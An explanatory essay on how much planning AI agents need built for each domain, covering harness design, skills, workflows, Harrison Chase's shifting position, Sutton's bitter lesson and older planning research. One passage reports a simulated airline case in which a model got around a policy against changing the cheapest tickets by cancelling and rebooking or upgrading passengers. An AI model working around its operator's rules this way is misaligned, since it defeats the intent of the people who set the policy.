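# General agents or purpose-built ones: how much planning has to be designed for each domain

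## Who does the planning in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, seeing the results and choosing again. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Software around the model carries out the actions it chooses. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and gather research. A general agent uses the same model and software across domains, and is given only the task and its materials. Other agents contain bespoke components, which are parts made for one domain: a fixed sequence of steps, a special tool, a checker, a written procedure or a specially trained model.

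Developers disagree about how many such parts complex work requires. Much of the disagreement is about planning, which means deciding which steps to take, in what order, and when to check, change course or stop.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic agent cycle as it works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The software assembles a prompt, the text the model will read, from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model outputs a final message.

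The model retains no information between calls. Anything from step 40 that it uses at step 41 has to be in the text it receives, and that text has a maximum length. Codex therefore replaces the history with a condensed version once the history grows past a threshold.

The harness is everything in this description apart from the model: tools, memory, control logic and standing prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the formula agent = model + harness and dates its spread to early 2026. The meaning of "harness" is still not settled. In older machine learning it meant a suite of tests, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), and many authors call an agent's harness a "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions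 and "harness" for the loop that runs them, though it also records the broad use of "harness" for everything but the model. The broad use suits a question about planning because the instructions and the loop can each hold part of a plan.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six jobs: turning raw signals into input the model can read, choosing what goes into the prompt, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or restricting what happens. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by its decisions, including when validation runs and when execution may stop. Those two are planning decisions, so even a general harness does a little of the planning in a working agent.

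Planning can be divided between an agent's harness and its model. In Codex, for example, the harness requires a plan and provides a tool called "update_plan" for writing it, but leaves the content to the model.

### Five places to keep a plan

A plan for an agent's work can come from the model's weights, the prompt, a skill, code, or a person who decides during the run.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Developers don't write plans into them directly. They train the model on text and often also by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results and leaves it to find its own methods. A habit like reproducing a bug before trying to fix it could come from either kind of training. Changing the habit takes more training, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that this is clumsy even for a single fact: to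 replace the name of a head of state, a developer must retrain or edit the model and risk side effects elsewhere. They also observe that models tend to work out long procedures afresh each time, so the same job can go differently on two runs. The weights are also unlikely to contain local knowledge, the facts and conventions of one organisation or tool that are missing from public text.

A prompt is much easier to change. The harness's developer writes the standing part, the user adds the request, and either can edit the text and try again. Hugging Face contrasts this with a mistake about context during training, which requires a new training run. Models use material in the middle of a long input less reliably, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a reason to select what goes in even when there is room for more. A prompt also can't enforce its instructions, so a model may skip a step that the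 prompt includes.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task needs it. The AI company Anthropic launched the format with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A sample skill for expense claims in Microsoft's *Agent Skills* contains instructions, a script that validates a claim, a list of policy questions and a report template. Its header names a finance team as author and gives a version number. The agent starts with only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments). It opens the instructions if the task seems to match, and the reference files only if it needs them. The person who knows the work can therefore write and revise the procedure without changing the harness. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), product managers and analysts already do this and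 can produce a first skill in under half an hour. That figure comes from the company promoting the format and doesn't measure quality. The typical failure is that the model never opens the folder because the description doesn't match the wording of the task.

In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code and the model fills in individual steps. (OpenAI's guides use the word more loosely, for any sequence of steps towards a goal.) Chase (2024), in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, ranked designs from all code to full autonomy, and later that year Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished workflows from agents that direct their own process. Microsoft's developer documentation recommends workflows for processes that have their own rules, such as when a document must always go through drafting, review, revision and approval in that order. To change the plan, programmers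 have to edit, test and release software, and the workflow fails on any case they did not write a branch for.

Code can also hold much smaller pieces of a plan, such as a verifier, which automatically tests whether a result is correct, or a restriction on a tool. When Anthropic built an agent to repair software, the model kept giving wrong file locations after moving to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only complete paths, and the errors stopped. This change replaced a precaution that they might otherwise have written into the prompt.

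Finally, a person can decide what the agent does next. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a setup in which the model proposes an action and the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects it. The person can change the plan immediately, without editing a file. But waiting for approval causes delays, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may approve everything. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises calling in a person when the agent has failed too often or when an action is risky, such as a large refund. It recommends this oversight for high-risk actions until confidence in the agent grows, which makes approval a temporary measure. A company might still want a person to answer for such payments however good the agent becomes.

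### One refund request under three designs

Vendors use refunds as an example for both agents and workflows. OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions that need judgement and so suit an agent, while Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate a workflow that sorts messages by type and handles each type with its own process.

A kitchenware shop refunds unused goods within thirty days of delivery, and a supervisor must approve any refund above £200. On 1 May the shop delivers a £240 mixer that a guest bought from a couple's wedding list. The couple marry on 14 June and ask to return the mixer on 27 June, 57 days after delivery. The website doesn't mention it, but the staff's convention for wedding-list gifts is to count the thirty days from the wedding and give the couple store credit, so that the guest never finds out.

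In a fixed workflow, the model sorts the incoming message, and the code looks up the order, counts 57 days since delivery and refuses the request. The model then writes a polite reply. All the planning happened months earlier, when a programmer chose to count from delivery. If the programmer had known about wedding lists, they could have added one more branch that gave the right answer every time.

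When a general agent is instead given a written procedure, in this case a refunds skill that includes the wedding rule, the model chooses its own steps. It opens the skill, finds that the order came from a gift list, looks up the date of the wedding, counts 13 days and proposes £240 of credit. The refunds manager who wrote the skill decided when the count of days starts and who gets the money, but left the model to work out how to check whether the rule applied.

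Without a workflow or a procedure, the agent may still plan sensibly. It can find the order, read the public policy and see that this was a gift, but it cannot deduce the convention. It may refuse the request, or it may try to help the couple by sending the money to the guest's card, which is the one outcome the staff wanted to prevent. Its best option is to ask a colleague or search old cases, if the harness allows either.

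| Decision | Fixed workflow | General agent with a written procedure | General agent with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps to take, and in what order | Programmer, in advance | Model, guided by the procedure | Model |
| When the thirty days begin | Programmer: at delivery | Refunds manager: at the wedding | Model, by guessing or asking |
| Who receives the money | Nobody, since the code refuses first | Refunds manager: the couple, as credit | Model |
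| Whether £240 may go out | The question never arises | Supervisor | Supervisor if the payment tool forces a pause, otherwise the model |

The last row also leaves out a difference within the middle design. When the £200 limit is only a sentence in the skill, the supervisor's role depends on the model following it. The payment tool can remove that dependence by blocking unapproved payments.

An agent can also follow the wording of a written rule while defeating its purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, describes a case from a simulated airline's service desk, where the policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. To help distressed customers, the model cancelled a booking and made a new one, or moved the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. When the testers reworded the policy to say that it ruled out every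 route to a change, the behaviour stopped. The model had planned well over several steps. The fault was in the written policy, and correcting it required no new harness.

### Measuring what a component adds

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its workflow is worth keeping. The quantity it needs is the workflow's marginal value, the difference a component makes when model, available information and budget stay the same. For a component *c*:

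marginal value of *c* = *S*(with *c*; *M*, *I*, *B*) − *S*(without *c*; *M*, *I*, *B*)

*S* is the score on a set of tasks, *M* is the model, *I* is the information available to the agent, and *B* is the budget of time, money or model calls. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes.

Say the shop replays 100 old requests, with invented results as follows.

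| | Correct without the workflow | Correct with the workflow | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 52 | 64 | +12 |
| Newer model | 78 | 80 | +2 |

A consultant who installs the workflow and the newer model in the same week can report a rise from 52 to 80 and credit the workflow with all 28 points, though it adds at most 12. A team that drops the workflow on the day it upgrades the model can make the opposite mistake. Its score rises from 64 to 78, so it may conclude that the workflow was holding the agent back by 14 points, when the workflow would still add two points with the newer model. The table also shows that a component has no single marginal value, because its contribution depends on the model and can shrink or grow when the model changes.

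Published scores often reflect several design changes at once. On WebArena, a test of tasks on working copies of websites, Anthropic reports 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 with general prompts and 68.0% for a system that combined several agents with prompts written for each site. Anthropic warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. The 2.7-point difference could come from the extra agents, the prompts or the tools, and the effect of each can't be worked out from these two scores.

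The amount of compute each setup can use matters for a similar reason. In a search test from the same system card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone and 87.0% when it could delegate work to copies of a smaller model. Those copies make their own model calls, so the 12.2-point difference measures the effect of delegation only if the single agent was allowed as much total compute.

For the shop, the most important condition is that the workflow and the plain agent have the same information. If the workflow's code contains the wedding rule and the plain agent isn't given it, the workflow will win, and most of its lead will come from the rule. Adding one sentence to the plain agent's prompt might produce the same gain.

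Saying that a task needs domain knowledge is different from saying that it needs a bespoke harness, and evidence for the first claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the second. In one article, Anthropic asserts the first and denies the second. It says it once expected agents for finance, research and marketing each to need their own tools and harness, but now builds one general agent and adds skills. It also says that general capability is not expertise, and that most people would rather have their taxes done by an experienced professional than by a mathematical genius working from first principles. This position is coherent, but it needs testing because Anthropic sells the general agent.

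The test would give a general agent everything the specialists know, as ordinary text, with the same model and budget as the purpose-built agent. If the general agent then does as well, it had lacked knowledge. If it reads the wedding rule and still miscounts the days or fails to look for the date, it lacks a method it can carry out reliably, and a few lines of code may be worth adding. The test doesn't settle whether to keep the supervisor's approval, which the shop may want even if the agent's proposals are always right. A bespoke harness should be judged by how much it still adds once the general agent has the same knowledge and the people in charge have kept the decisions they want to keep.

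## The argument that planning must be built for each domain, and the case against it

Harrison Chase is the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. In July 2024 he argued that anyone who wants an agent for a particular job will have to build much of its planning by hand, however good models become. Some of his supporting claims depend on how capable models are, and others would hold for any model.

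### Chase's argument in 2024

In *Planning for Agents*, Chase (2024) reports that nearly every developer complained that models could pick a sensible next action but planned badly over a long series of them. He says this happens because the model has to think about a distant goal and then return to one immediate step, and because the prompt grows with each action until the model gets distracted.

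His first remedy is to supply missing information. The prompt often leaves out something the model needs for a reasonable decision, so he tells developers to check what the model actually receives before they redesign anything. He then turns to the logic around the model, which he calls its "cognitive architecture".

Some architectures can be applied to any task. In "plan and solve", the model writes a plan and then carries out each step. In "Reflexion", it checks after a task whether it did the work correctly. Chase grants that both bring improvements but finds them often too general for agents in production, meaning those a business relies on. In production, he saw engineers do the planning themselves instead of leaving it to the model. They built steps for one domain, such as sorting requests into particular categories or running particular checks on an answer.

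Chase expected models to take over more of the general reasoning, and thought it foolish to bet against that. But he thought somebody would still have to tell the agent what to do. For complex tasks he preferred to give those instructions in code, which can be faster, more reliable and easier to debug than a prompt. He concluded that an agent for a specific task would need a custom architecture, which usually means a workflow.

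That conclusion doesn't follow from the need for instructions alone, because a prompt also tells an agent what to do, as Chase says himself. His argument also requires code to stay clearly better than text for complex tasks, which depends on how faithfully models follow text. In a podcast that year, Sequoia Capital's *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he had said that if models became really reliable planners, the best design would be a simple loop with every constraint written in the prompt, but he doubted that they would get that far. Where one step must always follow another, fixing the order in code saves effort and guarantees the order.

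His evidence was mostly what he had seen among developers, and he labelled the common view that models planned too poorly for real work as anecdotal. He also had a product to sell, and the post promotes LangGraph, LangChain's tool for building custom architectures. He may well have described the agents of 2024 correctly, but developers who go to LangChain for more control over an agent are not a random sample.

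Sequoia Capital, an investor in LangChain, made a broader version of the argument in *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, also from 2024. The essay places the most useful agents between those in which the model only chooses which fixed path to follow and those in which it decides everything. Its reason for favoring the middle is that a software engineer plans very differently from a scientist, and scientists at different companies plan differently from one another, so a general model can't efficiently contain all this reasoning.

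That reason is weaker for differences between professions than for differences between companies. Professionals write their methods down in textbooks and manuals, and a model trained on these can learn the methods of many professions, much as it learns many languages. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no search method outperforms the others when averaged over every possible problem, but professions face only a small and orderly share of those problems. Differences between companies are harder for a model to learn because companies publish little about them.

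The essay itself raises the possibility that custom architectures are a stopgap. It notes that developers once had to prompt models to reason in steps, which later models did by default. When Sequoia published the essay, the best agents solved 12–13% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

### AlphaCodium, Chase's main example

Chase's main example of a custom architecture was a workflow for programming problems. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) tested it on CodeContests, a collection of programming competition problems. Each problem comes with public tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs.

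The workflow has two phases. In the first, pre-processing, the model reasons about the problem in ordinary language, using bullet points, and writes extra tests. In the second, it writes a program in small modules, and the software runs the program against the public tests and the model's own. If the program fails, the model repairs it and the software runs it again. Programmers fixed the order of these steps in advance, and the model supplies the content of each one.

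The workflow consistently and significantly improved the results of several open and commercial models. It also outperformed earlier systems with much less computation. These gains appeared with the model held constant.

The source of the gain is less clear. AlphaCodium gives a model a fixed plan, but it also uses many more model calls than a single prompt and feeds back the results when the program fails. A general coding agent already has the extra calls and the feedback. Isolating the value of the fixed plan would require comparing AlphaCodium with an agent that could run the same tests on the same budget but choose its own order of work.

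Chase is right that this workflow wouldn't help anyone write an essay, but a general model can still learn a method that is specific to programming. Reading the problem carefully, writing tests first and rerunning them after each change are standard advice to programmers. A computer can also grade contest solutions, which makes contest problems well suited to reinforcement learning. Models did learn such methods. OpenAI's o3 later did better at contest problems without a hand-designed procedure than its predecessor o1-ioi had done with one.

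### Four claims inside the argument

The case for custom planning combines four claims: that the model lacks local knowledge, that it lacks the method, that it lacks information about what people want, and that code is more reliable than instructions.

Local knowledge is the easiest of these to accept. No model, however capable, can deduce the kitchenware shop's rule about wedding gifts. A better model is more likely to suspect that such a rule exists and look for it, but the rule has to be somewhere the agent can reach. Chase (2025) writes in *How to think about agent frameworks* that agents fail either because the model isn't good enough or because it received the wrong context, and that in his experience the cause is very often the context. He observes that Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten all handle customer support differently. Those differences show that each company's agent needs its own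 information, which could be supplied in a document to an otherwise identical agent.

Workflows do have one advantage in supplying information. In an earlier version of his argument, *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Chase (2023) distinguishes context that the developer's code "pushes" into the prompt from context that the model "pulls" by requesting it. In the shop, code could fetch the wedding date before the model starts, or the model could be left to work out that it needs the date. Chase found that the most reliable agents of 2023 depended heavily on pushing. A workflow can therefore seem to plan well when it is really supplying the right fact at the right moment. This advantage should shrink as models get better at requesting what they need.

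The second claim is that a model can have all the facts and still not know how to proceed. Better models can solve this problem more fully than the others, because training can supply methods. In 2025, however, Chase thought that a plain loop would probably be enough only if the model had trained on a lot of data specific to the task. His example was Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research reports, which runs a plain loop on a model trained for that work.

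Chase also cited a developer's complaint that new models had become worse inside Cursor, a code editor, because AI companies were optimising them for the terminal, a window for typed commands. If the complaint was right, a model can learn a method in one setting and fail to apply it in a closely related one. One developer's remark is thin evidence, and Chase offered his reading of it only as a possibility. But it does show that the disagreement about methods depends on how well a model can apply a method beyond the tasks on which it learned it.

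Even a model with every relevant fact and method may lack information about what people want from it. Chase says someone will always have to communicate this to the agent, which is close to true by definition. Suppose a couple call off their wedding and a guest's present comes back to the shop. If the staff have never discussed such a case, the agent can't look up whether the guest or the couple should get the credit. A better model could detect the gap sooner, suggest a rule and request approval before it pays anyone, but the choice would still be the shop's unless it decided to delegate it.

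This does little to support a custom harness, however, since the manager's answer fits in one sentence. In some fields the answers are much longer. Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence* describes a benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice from Harvey, a legal AI company. Experts wrote over 75,000 criteria to grade the tasks. Specifying good legal work is evidently a large job, and better planning doesn't remove it. But these criteria are text, so Harvey could use them to test a general agent as easily as a purpose-built one.

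The fourth claim, that code is more reliable than instructions, rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a procedure has ten compulsory steps and a model follows each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete all ten in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). At 99.9% per step, it will do so in about 99% of runs. A better model can therefore close most of the gap, but one failure in a hundred may still be too many for payments. Code also costs less to run when the steps never change, since looking up an order by a fixed rule needs no call to a model.

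But code is reliable only at doing what the programmer wrote, so the shop's fixed workflow would wrongly refuse the couple's mixer every time. Chase conceded in 2025 that reliability and predictability don't fully overlap. His reliability argument is strongest for short, stable rules, such as a block on unapproved refunds above £200, and much weaker as a reason to fix the entire order of work.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

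The strongest historical case against building methods into a system comes from *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it.

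Sutton supports the claim with examples from four fields. In chess, many researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision once programmed systems to look for edges and simple shapes, and later got much better results from neural networks that learned what to look for.

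Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds a system back. Adding it takes up researchers' time and complicates the system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He recommends building in only the methods by which a system can make discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

A workflow contains its developers' discoveries about how to do a task, and several writers on AI engineering have applied Sutton's lesson to agents in this way. Latent.Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, a 2025 article on Chase's dispute with OpenAI, says that people who work closely with the big AI companies favour simple agents because they have seen a single model update wipe out hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes a continuing cycle in which models absorb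 parts of the harness and engineers then delete those parts.

Many engineers felt that agents suddenly began to work around Christmas 2025, but McAteer reports that it is hard to tell why. McAteer credits models and harnesses improving together, and quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, who found the jump difficult to pin down. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the harness the models had made unnecessary.

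In each of Sutton's examples, researchers could give a system large amounts of feedback, which limits how far the examples apply to an agent in a company. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a recording can come with a transcript, and a photograph can come with a label. More computation let the systems learn more from that feedback. But an agent could simulate a million refunds without discovering the wedding rule, because the staff could just as reasonably have chosen another.

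Sutton's principle does apply to how the agent should find out about such a rule. He regards the details of the outside world as endlessly complex and wants systems that can discover them for themselves. For the shop, this would favour an agent that can search old cases and ask colleagues over one with a programmed branch for every exception. The agent would still need the shop's own rules, but it should have a general method for finding them.

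His time scale also matters. The shop has no reason to regret building a workflow that repays its cost in six months, even if next year's model makes it unnecessary, as long as someone then removes it. Sutton warns that people become psychologically committed to one approach, which is a risk for a team that has spent a year on a workflow. The winning systems in his own examples also used some specialised design. The chess program used special hardware and software, and vision networks kept the built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image.

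### How Chase's position changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, responding to an OpenAI guide that favoured simpler agents, Chase still expected most production systems to combine workflows with agents. He thought most tasks inside companies were probably too unusual for a plain agent loop to handle.

Three months later he released a general harness. In *Deep Agents*, Chase (2025) explains that it began with reports of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for work other than programming. He attributed its wide usefulness to four features: a long and detailed prompt, a planning tool, access to files, and the ability to hand parts of a task to "subagents" with narrower assignments. The planning tool is only a to-do list that performs no action, but writing the list keeps the plan in the prompt and helps the model stay on track. This general planning method closely resembles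 the "plan and solve" approach that Chase had found too general for production a year before.

In *Not Another Workflow Builder*, published in October, Chase (2025) argued that simple agents, consisting of a prompt and some tools, were becoming good enough for less complex tasks, but that highly complex tasks still needed workflows written in code. He expected simple agents to take on harder problems as models improved.

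The clearest revision came in a January 2026 interview with Chase, published as Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. He said that developers used to put task-specific features into LangGraph because models needed more structure. Those features were now moving into tools and written instructions, while the harness was staying more fixed. He thought there was "still the same level of complexity", expressed in ordinary language. He also expected that most people would eventually use a harness from LangChain or another supplier rather than build their own. In February, Chase (2026) explained in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* that developers could leave more decisions to models because the models had become better at reasoning.

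In a later talk, Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he said that many people built agents with custom architectures in 2023 and 2024, when models weren't good enough to run in a loop. He now recommends starting with a general harness and customising it more the less a task resembles what the model was trained on. Even then he would keep some parts standard. A legal agent may need its own harness, for example, but it should edit files with the tool its model learned to use in training. This advice is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because AI companies don't publish full lists of the tasks they train on. A developer usually has to run the general agent on the real work and see where it fails.

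LangChain's own experience gives Sutton some support. The company's agent Engine searches records of other agents' work for faults. When LangChain's engineers ran general coding agents on Engine's test tasks, they noticed that OpenAI's Codex performed very well because it wrote many small scripts to analyse the records. They then built the same method into Engine in a short project. The general agent had found a useful method before the specialists did. Chase gave no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

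Some of his customers still want fixed workflows for a different reason. He said that when LangChain shows Deep Agents to financial companies, they find it too frightening and ask for a design they can control. They want predictability, and might still object to the general agent even if it made fewer mistakes than the workflow.

Chase has therefore changed his mind about where the domain-specific part of an agent belongs and how much planning a developer can leave to the model, but he still thinks an agent needs a domain-specific part. In its August newsletter, LangChain (2026) summarised his view that companies that use AI for critical work or in their products will find that "generic intelligence will not be enough". The same newsletter announced a simpler version of Deep Agents that starts with 65% fewer tokens of input and performs comparably. That saving came from the general part of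 the harness, so it doesn't show whether companies can shorten their own instructions too.

His commercial interest has changed along with his position. In 2024 LangChain was promoting a tool for custom architectures, and it now also offers a general harness. Dina (2026) reports in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* that the new money will go into LangSmith, a platform for running, testing and governing agents whatever framework or model a company uses. LangChain therefore has less reason than before to defend workflows, but it still gains if companies believe agents need careful adjustment and supervision.

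At the talk, someone asked Chase whether harnesses would converge on one design or each company would have its own. He said he didn't know. Coding harnesses seemed to be growing more alike, he said, though OpenAI and Anthropic had settled on different ways to edit files and he couldn't explain why. He said that if one AI company concentrated on biology, its harness might become especially good at biology and the designs could begin to diverge again.

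## What theory and older planning research show

AI researchers argued over general and specialised planning long before language models existed. Their programs were simpler than today's agents, so it is easier to see where the benefit of specialisation came from.

### The General Problem Solver and DENDRAL

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*. They called it general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from the subject matter. To apply it to a new subject, a programmer supplied the objects, the operators that turn one object into another, and the possible differences between objects. In symbolic logic, for example, the objects were formulas and the operators were twelve rules for rewriting them.

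The main method in GPS was means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If the operator didn't apply yet, GPS set a subgoal of making it apply. Newell and colleagues compare this to a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The parent needs the car, the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. GPS used the same method in logic and trigonometry, where its proof that (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1 involved 33 goals and subgoals.

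A student would shorten that proof by turning everything into sines and cosines. GPS had no rule for this, so it did roughly the same thing in a more cumbersome way. Newell and colleagues thought the program would need to learn such heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help. They expected that, beyond a certain point, it would use most of its general heuristics to discover special ones for particular subjects. So even the inventors of GPS thought good performance would need specialised methods, but they wanted the program to find them itself.

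Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments left when an electron beam breaks the molecule apart. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) attributed much of the program's power to the chemical knowledge that guided its search.

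DENDRAL began with general methods. One part listed every chemically plausible structure, and another predicted the spectrum each would produce. This worked for some small molecules, but larger ones had too many possible structures. The team therefore added a planner that used rules for particular chemical families to narrow the kinds of structure the program considered. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg estimated that for one family, the amines, the specialised methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. They first published the generalisation "knowledge is power" in the same paper.

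In DENDRAL's detailed results, "knowledge" included both rules for interpreting data and an extra measurement. One of the amines has a formula that allows 2,156,010 structures. The rules for reading its mass spectrum cut these to 48,865, a factor of 44. A second instrument then showed how many methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) the molecule contained, which left one structure, a further factor of almost 49,000. DENDRAL needed specialised rules to interpret both instruments, but most of the narrowing depended on the extra measurement.

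Feigenbaum and colleagues kept the general methods, and DENDRAL fell back on them whenever it had no specialist rules for a family of compounds. The team also wrote a program that derived new specialist rules from the general theory of mass spectrometry, to replace long sessions of getting them from a chemist. It produced working rules for several families, including the amines. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, described the project's strategy as seeking generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. Newell and colleagues had hoped GPS would do something close to this. The two groups disagreed about how far general methods could go alone, but both thought a program might eventually write its own specialised methods.

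### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997, and it can seem to settle the dispute in favour of specialists. A search method tries candidates from a finite set *X*, and each time it learns the candidate's value *f*(*x*), which comes from a finite set *Y*. Take any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never try the same candidate twice, and any number of trials *m*. Then

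Σ_*f* P(*d_m* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_*f* P(*d_m* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *d_m* is the sequence of values found in the *m* trials, and the sum runs over every possible function *f* from *X* to *Y*. In words, if all possible problems count equally, a clever method does no better on average than trying candidates in alphabetical order, however performance is calculated from the values found.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first prize is in the first box opened in four arrangements, the second box in two, and the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. Choosing the next box based on what the previous ones contained doesn't change these numbers, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of one box don't help predict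 the contents of the others.

If an empty box never stands to the right of a full one, only four arrangements remain. A searcher who starts on the right finds a prize immediately in three of them, compared with only one for a searcher who starts on the left. The theorem no longer applies, because the problems share a structure that a method can use.

Real planning problems share much of their structure. Most actions change only a few things, large tasks usually divide into parts, and a plan that worked yesterday will often work today. A method that uses these regularities can do well in many domains. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems only if the set also contains every version of each problem with the same values reshuffled among its candidate solutions. The tasks people give agents are very unlikely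 to meet that condition.

The theorem does not favour purpose-built components either. A purpose-built method succeeds because its domain has structure, but the theorem does not show whether that structure is specific to one company or shared by thousands. It also assumes that a searcher can learn about the problem only by trying candidate solutions, whereas an agent first reads a description of its task and can choose a suitable method.

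### Ten local conventions

Missing local knowledge does limit general agents, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the kitchenware shop has ten conventions like the wedding rule, each of which could just as easily have gone the other way. If they are independent and the agent has no clue to any of them, its chance of guessing all ten correctly is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. It will get five right on average. A more capable model has exactly the same odds.

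Partial information improves the odds quickly. If the agent knows enough about shops in general to guess each convention correctly 90% of the time, it will get all ten right in about 35% of shops (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). If somebody tells it seven of the ten and it guesses the other three with a 50% chance of getting each right, it succeeds one time in eight. To be certain of all ten, it needs ten bits of information, equivalent to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

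The argument is not a reason to put this information in code, because a programmer who writes a refunds workflow without learning the conventions has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

It also does not cover an agent that has all the facts and still plans badly. Evidence on such agents has to come from tests in which every planner receives a complete description of the problem.

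### The planning competition of 2002

The International Planning Competition provided such a test. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011), the organisers' account of the 2002 contest, describes fourteen planners working on problems such as moving crates by truck, scheduling satellite observations and directing rovers on Mars. Each problem was written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language that states the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires and changes, so every planner had all the relevant facts.

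Eleven planners were fully automatic and used the same methods in every domain. The other three, SHOP2, TLPlan and TALplanner, also received advice that their developers wrote by hand for each domain. SHOP2's advice described how to break tasks into smaller ones. To transport a person, for instance, SHOP2 would select a plane, bring it to the person if necessary, board the person, fly to the destination and let the person off. TLPlan and TALplanner used rules about which situations to avoid.

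In all three, a general program searched for plans and read the advice as a separate input. *SHOP2* (2011), written by the planner's developers, compares the planner's advice to "standard operating procedures". The design is therefore closer to a general agent that opens a skill than to a workflow.

| Planner | Hand-written advice | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Yes | 904 | 899 |
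| TLPlan | Yes | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | Yes | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | No | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | No | 508 | 331 |
| FF | No | 284 | 237 |

The planners with advice solved almost everything, including several hundred large problems that the organisers had set aside for them. They were also faster. By Long and Fox's measure, TLPlan was about nineteen times as fast as LPG, the best automatic planner, on problems where actions take time. Long and Fox's results also show that FF, an automatic planner, solved 70 of the 76 large problems it tried, so their statement that these problems were beyond every automatic planner seems too strong.

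The advice did not consistently produce better plans. On the smaller problems that both groups attempted, neither group's plans were better throughout, and LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's at one of the four main levels of difficulty. The clearest exception was a set of satellite problems with trivial goals, where the score depended on how much data the satellites collected. FF met the goals with the shortest plans it could find and collected no data, while SHOP2 and TLPlan collected a great deal. The problem description included the scoring rule, but FF had no method for using it.

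These results can't show how much the advice itself improved performance. Long and Fox say a planner's contribution can't be separated from that of its rules. They also found that in several domains TLPlan's rules appeared to exclude no more possibilities than FF's general heuristic did, and they couldn't explain why TLPlan was still faster.

They had also hoped to measure the human effort behind the advice, but found no useful way to do it. In about two months, the teams had to study each new domain, guess at useful rules and test them in intense sessions. One competitor said the results would have been significantly worse with less time. SHOP2's developers report spending "a great deal of effort" on their planner's advice, and the advice for one version of one air-travel domain fills several printed pages.

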